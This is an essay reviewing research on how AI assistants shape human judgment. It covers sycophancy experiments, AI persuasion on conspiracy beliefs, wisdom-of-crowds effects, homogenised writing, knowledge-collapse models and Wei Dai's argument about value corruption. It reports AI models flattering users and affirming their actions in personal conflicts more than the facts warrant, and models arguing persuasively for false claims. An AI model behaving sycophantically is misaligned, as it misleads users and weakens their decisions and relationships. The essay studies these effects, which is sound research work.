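
Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but argues that people also came to use it for reflection and important decisions. That seems right, since people sometimes talk themselves out of a mistake. But the objection matters little here, because an assistant that never objects could harm people's judgment regardless of why reasoning evolved, if people test their own reasons less strictly than others do.

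A more serious limitation is that someone who solves the selection task can prove the answer to others. Mercier and Sperber rely mainly on tasks of this kind and acknowledge that studies of groups on other tasks have had very mixed results. A hiring panel can't prove in advance which applicant will do better, so a member who is right may still fail to persuade the others.

Groups can also make their members more extreme, because people who lean the same way tend to lean further after discussing the matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this the law of group polarization. Mercier and Sperber answer that their theory predicts it. When everyone agrees, each member offers reasons for the shared view and nobody examines those reasons critically, so they all leave with more reasons than they brought. When members disagree, discussion often brings them closer together.

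This is a good reply, but it means the theory gives less reason for optimism about discussion in general, because the benefit depends on disagreement. Mercier and Sperber describe debates among people who already agree as artificial, like those in committees and experiments. Chatbots may have made such debates much more common.

### What an agreeable partner should do

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm the user more than the facts warrant. If a person's usual discussion partner becomes a sycophantic assistant, the theory predicts roughly the same result as in a like-minded group. The person still offers weak reasons, the assistant adds more reasons for the same conclusion, and nobody tests either set, so the person becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

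Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this could happen even to a perfectly rational user. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and wonders whether the hidden rule is "even numbers that go up by two", which 100 possible sequences fit, or just "even numbers", which 1,000 fit. If a chatbot picks examples at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is ten times as likely to appear under the narrow rule. A user who began undecided should then be 91 per cent sure of the narrow rule after seeing it, and 99 per cent sure after a second such example. But if the chatbot picked the examples because they fitted the user's guess, it would have shown them under either rule, so they are no evidence for the guess.

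Batista and Griffiths tried a version of this game on 557 people, with "all even numbers" as the true rule. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
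| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot affected people much as it did when the researchers told it to confirm their guesses. People did better with random sequences than with ones chosen to contradict them, so simply contradicting people may not be the best remedy. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final confidence rating, so that comparison is somewhat less certain. In ordinary use, a chatbot can also supply facts and arguments, which this game largely ruled out.

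### Flattery about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in everyday advice. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 items, made up of requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and the researchers used only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of these cases. The forum's verdicts can be mistaken, but the result held up when the researchers used other people's judgments.

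They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The affirming version of the chatbot was about as affirming as leading commercial systems. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after affirmation than after criticism.

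| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to use the same adviser again. Many called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they probably hadn't noticed that an objection was missing.

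The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral comparison, so we can't tell whether affirmation made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, it is also unclear who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

### Thirty economic decisions

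Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money or how much tax someone owed. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, or to discuss the decision for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more supportive.

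The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the points it raised, on average, favoured the user's leaning. Yet it brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without AI, their decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The estimate falls to 0.13 if the three decisions with only two options are measured by people's certainty instead of their choice. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

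However, sycophancy did affect the participants. When the more supportive chatbot raised the share of favourable points to 77 per cent, the convergence almost disappeared, though people ended up no further apart than without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped mainly by giving people information. Opinions converged more in conversations that contained more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. Users may also expect flattery from a chatbot and so take its few objections seriously, just as an employer reads a lukewarm letter as a warning when it comes from a referee known to praise everyone. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. Both findings are correlations, so they support these explanations but don't prove them.

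Convergence isn't always an improvement. The evidence of better judgment comes only from the questions with correct answers, and it is hard to say that someone who sends a stranger $1.20 instead of $1.50 has judged better.

### How both results can be true

Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice. Suppose that after a quarrel, 50 per cent of people would apologise without advice, 55 per cent after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and 70 per cent after talking to a critical one. The ordinary chatbot would appear to make apologies rarer in the first study and more common in the second. Both studies found that more sycophancy moves people towards the view they started with.

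The topic also matters. A chatbot can calculate a tax bill from the tax schedule, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, which may leave out an insult. With less information to contribute, it may do little more than reassure the user. People may also care more about having been right in a quarrel than about how they divide $3. Conlon and Schwardmann also found convergence in decisions with a moral side, but these concerned matters such as giving and redistribution, not the participant's own past behaviour.

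The findings about users' preferences can be reconciled in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred affirmation to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-supportive chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may like some support without wanting ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the main chatbots in September 2026. All of them favoured the user's side. They had not become more sycophantic since 2024, so there is no sign of the race towards flattery that Cheng and colleagues fear, but there is no sign of improvement either.

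Riva and colleagues call for direct comparisons between the settings. The most useful study would repeat the live chats about real conflicts and add a group without a chatbot. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that ordinary sycophantic advice is better than none on questions where the chatbot has relevant facts. In personal conflicts, sycophantic advice does less than criticism to get people to make amends, and nobody knows whether it is worse than no advice.

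### When AI supplies the objection

A chatbot can also give well-informed objections to people who rarely hear them. Few friends or relatives could answer a conspiracy theorist's detailed claims about the temperature at which steel weakens, for example. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and remained below its starting level two months later.

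Later work by the same researchers suggests that the model persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, because the effect largely disappeared when it had to argue without them. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people can judge others' reasons well. But Costello and colleagues have also found that a model told to argue for a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it about as much as a model arguing against it lowers belief. People's strictness towards others' arguments evidently gives them limited protection against fluent arguments for false claims.

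AI can also mediate between people who disagree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 on a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, and the system drafted a statement that it predicted they would all endorse. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

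That is useful for a group that has to agree on a policy. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because the questions had no answer key and members could agree more without being closer to the truth. They also exchanged views through the system instead of arguing with one another, so they got little practice answering an opponent.

A debate among AI agents may be a poor substitute for a human opponent, because the agents can reach full agreement more often than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replaced each person in 100 of the DeliData groups with an AI agent that started from that person's own answer to the card puzzle. Of the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. When AI agents replaced the people in those groups, the figure was 85 per cent in an ordinary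 chat mode and 96 per cent in a reasoning mode.

The reasoning agents mostly agreed on the right answer, perhaps because the puzzle is famous. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the agents still agreed in 99 per cent of groups, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The main tests used a single DeepSeek model, though a smaller model from another company also agreed too readily. Different instructions might make the agents agree less readily. Still, a user who takes agreement among several copies of a model as a sign of accuracy could be badly misled.

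### Objections from a machine and from a person with a stake

A good argument should be equally good whoever makes it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort listeners put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort. In a test they report, people gave similar ratings to equally strong arguments whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted.

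Experiments with AI suggest the same thing. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed an AI system had written the reply trusted its source less than those who believed a person had, but the reply influenced both groups equally. In a 2025 follow-up to the conspiracy experiments, the model was similarly persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human expert.

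Someone's decision to object can also be informative, apart from the argument they give. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and a colleague objects to 60 per cent of flawed plans and 10 per cent of sound ones. When the colleague objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 20 to 60 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.20), before anyone has heard the reasons. A chatbot that a manager has told to criticise every plan will object to all of them, so the chance stays at 20 per cent until the manager has evaluated its criticism. The criticism is enough on its own if it identifies an error in a spreadsheet, but it helps much less if it is a prediction that customers won't like the product, which the manager may not be able to check.

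Earlier research on people supports the distinction between sincere and assigned disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with group members assigned to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking, even though both made similar arguments. These were small laboratory studies. An AI system that objected only when it found a real problem would be closer to the sincere dissenter.

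People with a stake have other advantages as objectors. The other person in a quarrel knows what the user left out of the story, and an engineer who will have to repair a machine may know which part always breaks. These people are also harder to avoid than an AI. Costello and colleagues paid their participants to stay for the whole conversation, but a user at home can close the window or ask for a more sympathetic answer.

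A stake can also distort an objection, as when a colleague opposes a project because it would take money from their own. And some people never hear sincere objections because their employees are afraid of them. A chatbot could help them a lot if they ask it to look for problems and then check its findings themselves. An employee who is nervous about a proposal could do the same before showing it to anyone. But both must already suspect that they might be wrong, whereas a colleague can object to a plan that its author thinks is perfect.

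## Independent opinions and the shared stock of knowledge

People also improve one another's judgment without speaking. When many people answer the same question separately, their mistakes partly cancel out. Strangers can also use the solution to a problem years after someone publishes it. People can't detect the loss of either benefit by examining their own judgments, which may even be getting better.

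### How mistakes cancel out

The average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, an effect that researchers call the wisdom of crowds. It follows from an equation that holds for any set of numbers:

(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses

The crowd's guess is the average of its members' guesses, and the variance is the average squared distance between each guess and that average. The equation holds because each person's error is the crowd's error plus the person's distance from the crowd's guess. If we square this sum and average over everyone, we get the crowd's squared error plus the variance. The cross term disappears because the distances above the average cancel those below it.

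Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 120 and 130. Their squared errors are 400, 100, 400 and 900, which average 450. The variance of the guesses is 425, so the squared error of the average guess is 450 − 425 = 25. The average guess is 105, which is off by 5, while the best individual guess is off by 10.

All four then consult the same AI assistant, which suggests 108, and they move most of the way towards it. They now guess 104, 106, 110 and 112. Each guess is closer to the truth than before, and the average squared error falls from 450 to 74. But the variance falls from 425 to 10, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 74 − 10 = 64, which means the crowd is now off by 8 instead of 5.

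Each of the four people was right to follow the assistant, because its suggestion was better than any of their own guesses. But it was worse than the average of those guesses, which none of them knew. If the assistant had suggested 102, the crowd would have improved along with its members. A shared assistant can therefore make a crowd less accurate when it is more accurate than each member but less accurate than their average.

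In this equation, variety alone doesn't make the crowd more accurate. If the four people had each moved halfway towards their average of 105, the variance would have fallen from 425 to about 106, but the average squared error would have fallen by the same amount, so the crowd would still have been off by 5. A loss of variety also matters only where people's judgments are combined, as in an election, a market or a hiring panel.

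### When people see each other's answers

Psychologists and sociologists were arguing about shared influences on crowds before anyone had a chatbot. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers after seeing what others had said. They report three effects:

- The answers became more alike, but the group's error did not shrink.
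- The truth moved towards the edge of the range of answers. The same thing happened in the example above, where 100 lay well inside the first set of guesses and outside the second. Anyone who asked all four people for advice would have ended up confidently wrong.
- People became more confident as their answers converged, although they were no more accurate.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that the harm depends on who influences whom. They randomly assigned people to answer alone, in a decentralised network where everyone had equal influence, or in a centralised one where one person's answers reached everybody. The tasks included estimating the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and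 got worse in the centralised ones.

Influence can improve a group's average if the people furthest from the truth change their guesses most. Suppose the truth is again 100, and two people guess 90 and 130, which average 110. The first knows the subject better and moves only a tenth of the way towards the average, to 92. The second moves halfway, to 120. Their average falls to 106. In a centralised network, the group instead moves towards the guess of whoever is in the middle, whether or not that person knows about food.

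Whether influence helps also depends on the group's first guesses. A group whose members nearly all guess too low could benefit from one influential person who guesses higher. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that centralisation and the distribution of first guesses together determine whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had used a mathematical model and similarly found that influence is neither good nor bad for crowds in general. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other.

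An assistant that everyone consults is like the person at the centre of a group. It may know far more than any person, which is a good reason to listen to it. But people who consult it privately don't see who else has done so. A committee member who hears three colleagues suggest the same figure will probably count three opinions, though all three may have got it from the assistant.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

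People could keep their mistakes more independent by using assistants from different companies, if those assistants made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this by asking three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers they had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

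If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is about as good as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people are worth about 2.1.

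This comparison probably exaggerates how similar the models' mistakes are. Spiro measures an error as the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two perfect forecasters of a fair coin would both say 50 per cent every time, and their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 comes from this kind of chance in the outcomes. A fair comparison with people would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

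The models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with an average squared error between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the crowd. Forecasters who all deferred to one of these models would therefore have risked the loss in the four-person example. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters had begun to defer to AI models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect if both were moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second measurement came from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

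### AI can also break up shared mistakes

People make the same mistakes as one another even without AI, especially if they had the same teacher. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 576 medical trainees who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees heard the same lecture, practised on ten cases and then diagnosed 30 more. Some had help from an AI system during practice, during diagnosis or both. The system marked the suspicious spot and estimated the chance of cancer, and it was right on 25 of the 30 cases.

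The researchers then combined the trainees' diagnoses into simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During practice only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

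Voting raised accuracy by about three points for trainees who had never had AI, but by seven for those who had it during diagnosis. The AI probably corrected some of the trainees' shared misconceptions, leaving mistakes that varied more from person to person. Trainees who had AI only during diagnosis disagreed with 67 per cent of its wrong answers and 23 per cent of its right ones, so they were not simply copying it. Committees of trainees who had AI help throughout were more accurate than the AI alone.

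Help during practice made individual trainees more accurate, but their committees fell slightly further short of the accuracy they could have reached if their members' errors had been independent. This may be because the trainees had all learned from the same annotated examples.

These results show that a shared assistant can improve both a crowd's combined judgment and its members' individual judgments. The results may not apply to chatbots, because a probability and a marked scan leave the user more to decide than a confident explanation does. The committees also never met, so their members could not persuade each other.

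### Stories, sales pitches and research topics

Most research on whether AI makes people's work more alike concerns writing. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 people wrote short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others evaluated the stories. The AI ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. A writer who wanted a better story had good reason to use the ideas, and only someone who read the whole collection could have noticed the similarity.

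In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked whether people would avoid this if they had a reason to. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in a second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 Mini freely. The researchers promised some writers a bonus for quality and others a bonus for being among the most original.

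The main measures of similarity used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style. Texts that people wrote with AI were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons. The AI's own first drafts were even more alike, and many of its stories began with "I woke up". Writers removed much of this similarity by editing and making further requests to the AI.

Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted sales pitches more varied on six of seven measures, though they remained less varied than pitches by people working alone. The stories also became more varied on most measures, but too little to rule out chance. Writers still used the AI but copied less from it. In the median pitch, 87 per cent of three-word sequences came from the AI when the bonus was for quality, and 67 per cent when it was for originality. Texts written for the originality bonus were somewhat worse technically.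 Writers had to compete for that bonus, while everyone who met a standard could get the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the difference.

AI can also reduce the differences between cultures' writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that AI suggestions made texts by Indian and American participants more alike within each country, and even more so between the two. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a person took over one stage of an otherwise automated process of planning, writing, reviewing and revising stories. The balance between creativity and variety depended on which stage the person took over.

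A story has no right answer, so these experiments don't show that anyone's judgment got worse. They are evidence about the variance in the crowd equation, but a crowd's accuracy also depends on how wrong its members are. For example, if a chatbot steers a thousand people away from the same false belief, their opinions will become less varied and more accurate.

Scientists exercise judgment when they decide which questions deserve their time. Riva and colleagues describe a study in which Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published more and received more citations, but research that used AI was concentrated on topics with plenty of data. Each scientist may have chosen sensibly, but their combined choices may have left fewer people working on questions with little data. The study is observational, so other differences between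 fields could explain part of the pattern. It also covers several generations of AI tools and provides little evidence about chatbots in particular.

AI systems learn from people who have learned from AI systems. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) models a system that trains on people's beliefs and then feeds its summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across different settings. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. These are mathematical results, and nobody has yet tested them on real systems.

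### How accurate advice could shrink general knowledge

Independent errors are useful only if people know something to begin with. Much of what they know comes from other people's past effort, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that AI could reduce that effort. Their model works as follows:

1. A good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much money a particular investor can afford to lose, is useful mainly to that investor.
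2. Learning takes effort and produces both kinds at once. In the model's terms, effort yields a private signal about a person's own situation and a small public signal that adds to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and may also post the solution for others.
3. People decide how much effort to make by considering their own benefit. They ignore the benefit to strangers, so they make less effort than would be best for everyone.
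4. AI then gives each person accurate advice about their own situation. They have less to gain from working it out, so they make less effort.
5. The public signal gets weaker. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date, as when a new disease appears, so the stock of general knowledge shrinks.
6. People who know less in general can do less with facts about their own case. This gives them even less reason to learn, and the stock shrinks again.

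Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is high when people's shared estimate of how the world works is close to the truth. It changes from one period to the next according to

1 ÷ *X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 ÷ (*X*ₜ + *λNe*) + *σ*²

where *e* is each person's effort, *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is how much a unit of effort contributes, and *σ*² is how much the world changes between periods. Effort and pooling raise precision, and change lowers it.

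An invented example with easier arithmetic shows how the stock settles. Let *K* be a community's general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year a tenth of it goes out of date, and people's efforts add *K*²(100 − *K*) ÷ 16,000. The formula includes *K*² because people who know more get more out of learning, and (100 − *K*) because less is left to discover as *K* approaches 100.

At a stock of 80, people add 8 units a year and lose 8, so the stock stays at 80. This steady state is stable because the stock returns to 80 after a small disturbance. At 20, people add 2 units a year and lose 2, but this steady state is unstable because a stock of 21 grows towards 80 and a stock of 19 shrinks towards zero. Now suppose AI lowers the effort people make at every level of the stock.

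| Reduction in effort at any given stock | Tipping point | Stable stock above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| 20 per cent | 28 | 72 |
| 40 per cent | None | None |

A 20 per cent reduction shrinks the community's stock of knowledge by a tenth. With a 40 per cent reduction, people always add less knowledge than they lose, and the stock falls towards zero from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. When the stock was near 50 units, it would be falling by only about 0.3 units a year, so an observer might think it had levelled off.

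Removing the AI might not reverse the damage. In the example, if people gave it up after the stock had dropped below 20, the stock would keep falling. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose suspending AI advice until the stock has recovered and then permanently limiting its accuracy. In their model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, but people are best off with moderately accurate AI, because the loss of general knowledge caused by very accurate AI outweighs the benefit of its better advice.

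Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to cope with unfamiliar problems and finds a similar trap, in which falling below a tipping point has lasting effects. But the result reverses if AI leads people to explore more, for instance by giving them competing explanations to test.

### The assumptions behind collapse

Whether a tipping point exists depends mainly on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, there is one only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. At 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the community can recover from any starting point above zero. Nobody has measured this elasticity. It probably varies a lot between occupations, since doctors have to complete years of training however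 good the AI is, while amateur investors don't have to learn about bonds. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will erode knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training.

The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the model's weakest point. AI has predicted protein structures that biologists everywhere can use, and it finds mathematical proofs that anyone can check. It can also make people's own efforts more useful to others, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

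The invented example shows that this objection is strong. Suppose AI cuts effort by 40 per cent but adds 2 units of general knowledge a year, a quarter of what people used to add at a stock of 80. The stock then settles at about 74 instead of collapsing. If AI adds 4 units, the stock settles at about 83, which is higher than before AI. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include new knowledge from AI. In that version the stock never falls to zero, but it is still lower when AI advice is more accurate. However, they hold AI's contribution fixed as its advice improves, and in practice better systems would probably contribute more.

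Another assumption is that advice about a person's own case is worthless to them if they lack general knowledge. This seems true of a surgeon, who could not safely follow instructions without knowing any anatomy, but not of a patient, who can benefit from the correct dose of a medicine without understanding how it works. The more completely an AI agent can carry out a task by itself, the less its user needs to know. Somebody still has to notice when the agent is wrong, but a few experts may be enough.

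In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. The model therefore has no older people to teach younger ones, and nobody who learns for enjoyment. Either group would probably slow the decline in general knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi add that the model leaves out new skills that people might develop by working with AI, and that its remedy is unrealistic because no company wants to make its own product less accurate. They also point to false alarms about earlier technologies, while accepting that AI may be different. They conclude that AI gives people a real incentive to contribute too little to common knowledge, but that a collapse is only one possible result. They are harsher about social media posts that presented the paper as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis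 "purely theoretical".

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

The best evidence for part of the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In a 2024 study reported by Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with similar ones and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general loss of interest in programming can't explain the fall. The decline has continued since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

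Researchers have therefore observed two of the steps in the model. In the experiments on practice, some people put in less effort when AI gave them answers, and on these websites people contribute less in public. Nobody has shown that the stock of general knowledge is shrinking, or that people make less effort because there is less of it to build on. The tipping point is only a mathematical result. Riva and colleagues likewise describe the erosion of shared knowledge as a theoretical possibility that no one has observed in an organisation.

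Kallel and El Louadi suggest looking for a decline in the quality of AI advice in fields where people have stopped contributing. Such a decline would be worrying, but its absence wouldn't refute Acemoglu and colleagues. In their basic model, the accuracy of AI stays fixed, and its advice loses value because people no longer know enough to use it. Kallel and El Louadi also propose a more direct test, which would use staggered rollouts of AI assistants to measure how much less people contribute to shared records after a rollout. The test would have to count people who stop contributing altogether as well as those who contribute less.

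A large fall in public contributions might mean only that the same reasoning now happens in private chats or on a company's internal pages. A programmer who solves a rare bug with a chatbot may explain the problem just as carefully as they would have on Stack Overflow. If the chatbot's owner trains its next model on the conversation, the solution may even reach more people than a public post would. But other programmers can't read the conversation, point out a mistake in it or add a better solution.

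## Moral reflection, where there is no answer key

When a programmer posts a bad solution in public, other people can run the code and show that it fails, but they have no such test for the view that eating meat is wrong, or that a daughter should give up her career to look after her father. People examine such views through reflection, which probably depends on its surroundings as other kinds of judgment do. However, most of the tests described so far work only when there is a correct answer.

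Researchers can't use the lens model to measure the accuracy of moral judgments without an agreed truth. They can still measure how consistent a person is and which considerations carry most weight with them, but not whether those weights are right. Studies that plant errors in a chatbot's answers have the same problem, because researchers have to know which answers are wrong. A withdrawal study could show that people judge moral questions differently after losing a chatbot, but not that they judge them worse.

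Consistency, satisfaction and wide agreement are weak substitutes for an answer key. A person can hold a cruel opinion consistently. Satisfaction is a poor guide because people in the sycophancy experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Wide agreement is also a poor guide, since most people in many past societies accepted slavery.

### Mistakes that show up anyway

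Researchers can sometimes tell that moral judgment has gone wrong without knowing the right answer. If an irrelevant detail changes people's answers, some of them must be answering badly.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The order in which the philosophers read the versions affected their judgments as much as it affected those of other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about the case in different ways did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who reported having a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected.

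AI advice can have a similar influence. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl noticed that ChatGPT sometimes produced arguments for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes arguments against it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they showed each of 767 Americans one of these arguments before asking about such a dilemma. People's answers moved towards the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Four in five said the advice had not affected them, so the dependency was hidden from most of them.

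The advice was a short text from an early chatbot, and participants faced no consequences for their answers. Newer models may also be more consistent. But a model that always argued for the same side would pass this kind of test, however bad its argument was.

People may also have good reasons to listen to a chatbot. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These ratings show which advice people would probably follow, but not which advice was better.

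### Why reflection matters for aligning AI

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what people really want. People often ask for things they would reject if they thought longer, so some plans aim at what they would endorse on reflection. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Other plans refer to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for when someone's general principles and particular judgments fit together.

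These plans use reflection as the standard of success. If reflection goes wrong, the AI system pursues the wrong goal with the approval of the people it consulted. A ship's crew can check its position fix against radar, but these plans have no independent way to check the result of reflection.

An alternative is to keep learning people's values as they change. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, called this approach promising, though nobody yet knew how to make it work. It would avoid having to settle questions such as the nature of personal identity once and for all. But an AI system that changes people's surroundings may also change what they want, and could end up serving wishes it had created.

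### Wei Dai's argument

In late 2018 Wei Dai set out why even a helpful AI system might damage people's values. Forethought describes Dai as a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Systems that learn from data often fail on inputs unlike the data they learned from. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to fool them. An image classifier may call a panda a gibbon after someone alters the picture too slightly for a person to notice.
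2. Human values also developed in a narrow range of conditions, through evolution and upbringing. Dai sees no reason to expect them to be free of the same weakness.
3. People's values therefore probably give sensible answers only within a limited range of situations. Outside it, their answers may be close to random.
4. AI could push people outside that range while trying to help. It could give them new powers faster than their moral development can keep up, offer options that they find irresistible, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.
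5. So an AI system could corrupt people's values even if it did what they asked and nobody intended any harm.

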